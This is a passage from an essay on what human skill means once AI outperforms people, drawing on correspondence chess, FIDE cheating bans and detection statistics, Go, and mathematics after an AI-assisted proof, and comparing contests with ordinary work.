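Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd title with two wins and 14 draws, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In older games, he could beat opponents by finding ideas that engines missed. In one position, a published guide recommended castling. Engines of the time also recommended it because White would come out a pawn ahead, although Black could set up a blockade and hold the draw. Edwards instead moved a rook, which led to a different endgame that White could win. The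 engines could not calculate far enough ahead to detect this.

After engines based on neural networks arrived, Edwards thought the only remaining hope for humans was to manoeuvre slowly in positions where the pawns are locked together. Edwards tried this in the 32nd final with a four-step plan to force an opponent's pawn down the board. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and part of the plan would have taken longer than that. Edwards had to try something else, and the game was drawn. One of Edwards's two wins in that final came from a clerical error.

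Edwards told American Chess Magazine (2023) that a human contributes an effective interface between human reasoning and computing. But much of Edwards's advice is to interfere less. Edwards warns players not to follow their own preferences in the opening, and gives up a favourite defence because it risks a loss in correspondence play.

These players participate genuinely, since they are free to reject the engine's move. At the top level, though, nearly any change they could make would be for the worse. They are like the reviewer of an AI that makes very few errors, except that a draw limits how much they could gain from a better idea. Equally good ideas on both sides would also lead to a draw, so the results alone can't show that players have stopped thinking.

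*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) estimates that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws, and describes a trial of a new scoring system. A win earns five points. In a draw, a player with more material at the end gets three points and the opponent gets one, but if neither has more, each gets two. This could produce a clear winner more often, but someone could also adapt an engine to the new scoring. One reader objected that correspondence chess is no longer necessary because computers already play each other in their own tournaments.

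Many players evidently disagree. Entries to the preliminary stage of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. However, Tani reports that the 34th final started with only 15 players because the ICCF could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part. Correspondence players are becoming something like Bostrom's hobbyists, though machines do most of their calculating.

### Phones, statistics and bans

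Over-the-board chess stays human only because organisers make cheating difficult. At the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024, arbiters learned of a phone in a toilet with a note asking people not to touch it because a guest would answer it at night. A cleaner had found another phone there the day before. Suspicion fell on Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster among the world's top 100 players. He later admitted using a phone to open a chess app during play, according to *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025) by FIDE, the international chess federation.

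Shevchenko's lawyers argued that this was a clumsy, uncompleted attempt at cheating. The federation's Fair Play Commission replied that its rules treat attempts as cheating, partly because players caught with devices say they never used them and it is hard to prove otherwise. The rules penalise the conduct whether or not the player gained from it. It is also much easier to prove that a player hid a phone than that someone left a file unread.

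FIDE (2025) banned Shevchenko for three years for cheating, with one year suspended, and revoked his grandmaster title. Only three players had lost that title before, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*. People admire the skill the title represents, so revoking it also takes away status. Organisers also search players. TarjeiJS (2025) reports in *FIDE Bans Dutch Teenager After Phone Found Hidden In Sock* that a 19-year-old also received a three-year ban, for hiding a phone in a sock at a Dutch tournament with 230 entrants in 2024. Another player was banned for one year for refusing a body scan, according to *Kirill Shevchenko Receives 3-Year Ban For Cheating Incident, Admits to Hiding Phone*.

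Statistics are much weaker evidence than a phone. Analysts compare a player's moves with an engine's and calculate a z-score, which shows how far the agreement exceeds what they would expect from someone of that strength:

*z* = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation

Under FIDE's rules, a z-score of 2.5 or more can count against a player when there is other evidence. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 1 honest player in 160 reaches that level by luck, so a tournament with 230 honest players would produce one or two. In Shevchenko's case, three of eight tests on a single game reached the threshold. The Fair Play Commission conceded that it could not pick out one game and ignore the other tests. It also conceded that statistics could not prove the case against him, but said they did not clear him either.

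A player who cheats sparingly is harder to catch. Suppose a player normally matches the engine's choice on half their moves, and each match is independent. Over 40 moves, they would expect 20 matches, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Consulting an engine on three of those moves adds an average of 1.5 matches, which raises the z-score by less than 0.5. Three well-chosen moves could be enough to win a game, but the player would have to cheat this way for about 28 games before their expected z-score reached 2.5.

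This limitation matters more online because organisers cannot search the player's home. A player who only rarely consults a second phone beside the screen leaves no trace of it in the moves. Cameras help, but an arbiter still has less control than in a supervised hall.

Weak evidence also makes it easy to accuse innocent people. In July 2026, FIDE announced a two-year ban, half of it suspended, for the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik over public statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. Its disciplinary commission found that he had engaged in bullying and made unjustified public accusations. It did not decide whether his method of detecting cheats was valid, because he had not fully disclosed it. FIDE therefore punishes both secret help and unfounded public claims about it. Offices have no equivalent system, and suspicion of AI use there can damage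 a person's reputation without a hearing.

### Go players and borrowed judgment

Searching players for phones does not reveal where their ideas came from. Edwards prepared two of the winning surprises described in the 2023 article well before the games, and says one was a human idea confirmed by computer. If a player memorised such a move and used it in a supervised hall, the arbiter would correctly record an unaided game, even though an engine had helped choose the move weeks earlier.

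The best evidence on what people learn from machines comes from Go, in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. Previously unplayed moves also became more common, and became associated with better play.

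The finding counts against the fear that strong machines make people give up. But a move can be new to human games and still come from a program that the player studied at home. A player who memorised the program's choices would also score very well on a measure that uses the program as its standard. Separately analysing positions that nobody could have prepared would test understanding better. If players still improved in those positions, they must have learned something they could apply themselves.

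Judgment learned from a machine is as genuine as judgment learned from a teacher. When an opponent does something unexpected, a player who understands why a move works can respond, but one who has only memorized it will soon not know what to do. Opponents in a supervised game therefore test whether a player understands what they have learned, in a way that few customers or managers can.

Organisers can also make memorising less useful by randomising the starting position. Michigan Public describes a 2025 game between Carlsen and a large crowd of online players that used Chess960, which arranges the back row of pieces in one of 960 ways. Preparing for each position for 20 hours would take 19,200 hours. Players can still learn general lessons from engines, but they have to work out more of the game at the board.

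### Mathematics after the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has contests too, but most mathematicians are trying to establish theorems. In November 2026, a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and AI settled several other famous problems that year. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

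Mathematicians have faced a smaller version of this before. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used long computer calculations to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston (1994) thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand it as well as know that the theorem was true, and that doubt about the theorem had little to do with it. He held that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding.

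If that is right, some mathematical thinking has to stay human by definition, because nobody can understand a proof on another person's behalf. Understanding is therefore more secure than discovery against replacement by machines. A mathematician who reads a machine's proof until its main idea is clear does intellectual work, as does a Go player who studies a program's moves.

However, it changes who has reason to pay for the work. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true and may never read the proof. Students and other mathematicians want to understand the proof, but an AI might explain it to them better than a colleague could. People would then still seek understanding for themselves, but fewer employers would need anyone to have it.

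Credit is harder to assign in mathematics than in chess. A mathematician may choose the problem, suggest a promising approach or supply the decisive step, and the finished proof may not show which. A prize for the theorem could reward anyone who asked a sufficiently good AI the right question. A committee that wants to reward human insight would need evidence of how the proof was produced, just as a certifier of novels needs evidence of how they were written. Universities have the same problem when they judge job candidates by their published theorems.

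Mathematics competitions test what people can do unaided. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school pupils work on six problems in two supervised sessions of four and a half hours each. The people who set the problems already have solutions, so the pupils' answers are needed only to measure the pupils' ability. An AI that can solve all six problems doesn't make the answers a worse measure, provided that the pupils cannot consult it.

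### Why work is different from a contest

A chess tournament likewise exists to compare people. Spectators in Geneva did not need good moves the way a patient needs a good diagnosis, and replacing Gukesh with an engine would have improved the play but destroyed the event. In most work, the result matters more than how the people producing it compare. Kasparov's joke that only the moves count fairly describes what people want from a surgeon, an accountant or a bridge designer.

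Chess can also ban engines with little harm. The moves are worse, but the comparison between players is fair and no third person suffers. If a country banned its hospitals from using an AI that reduced errors, competition between them would also stay fair, but more patients would be harmed. The Texas law on insurance denials comes closest to the chess rule, but it is harder to enforce. Chess arbiters can search players for phones and watch a room for a few hours, whereas insurance reviewers work at computers all year.

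Correspondence chess is therefore the better guide to ordinary work, since it allows engines and players want the best result. Edwards calls it a "canary in the coal mine" for doctors, lawyers and accountants, and expects their professions to come under stress within a decade. The warning deserves attention because highly skilled players with days for each move still ended up with little to add to the engines' play.

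But the comparison also overstates the threat in some ways. A chess engine has complete information about the position and an exact definition of winning. A doctor may hear something from a patient that is never entered into the software, and a lawyer may have to help a client decide what they want. Correspondence chess also limits what a player can add, because a perfect defence leads to a draw whatever the opponent does. People can add more where information is missing or the goal is unsettled, until AI can be used to question people in the same way.

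Some parts of law and government are more like contests than medicine is. An election exists to find out what voters choose, so a machine that voted more wisely on their behalf would defeat the purpose. The same could be true of juries if people value the judgment of fellow citizens for its own sake. But voters can copy an AI's recommendation in private, and jurors could consult one at home. Poll workers check who votes, but for good reasons of secrecy they don't check how voters decided.

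Employers could still test their staff in a supervised hall. A hospital might ask its doctors to diagnose a set of cases without AI every year, with their phones left outside the room. The test would show whether they had kept the skill and give them a reason to practise it. Like a licence, though, it would not show whether they used the skill with their patients.
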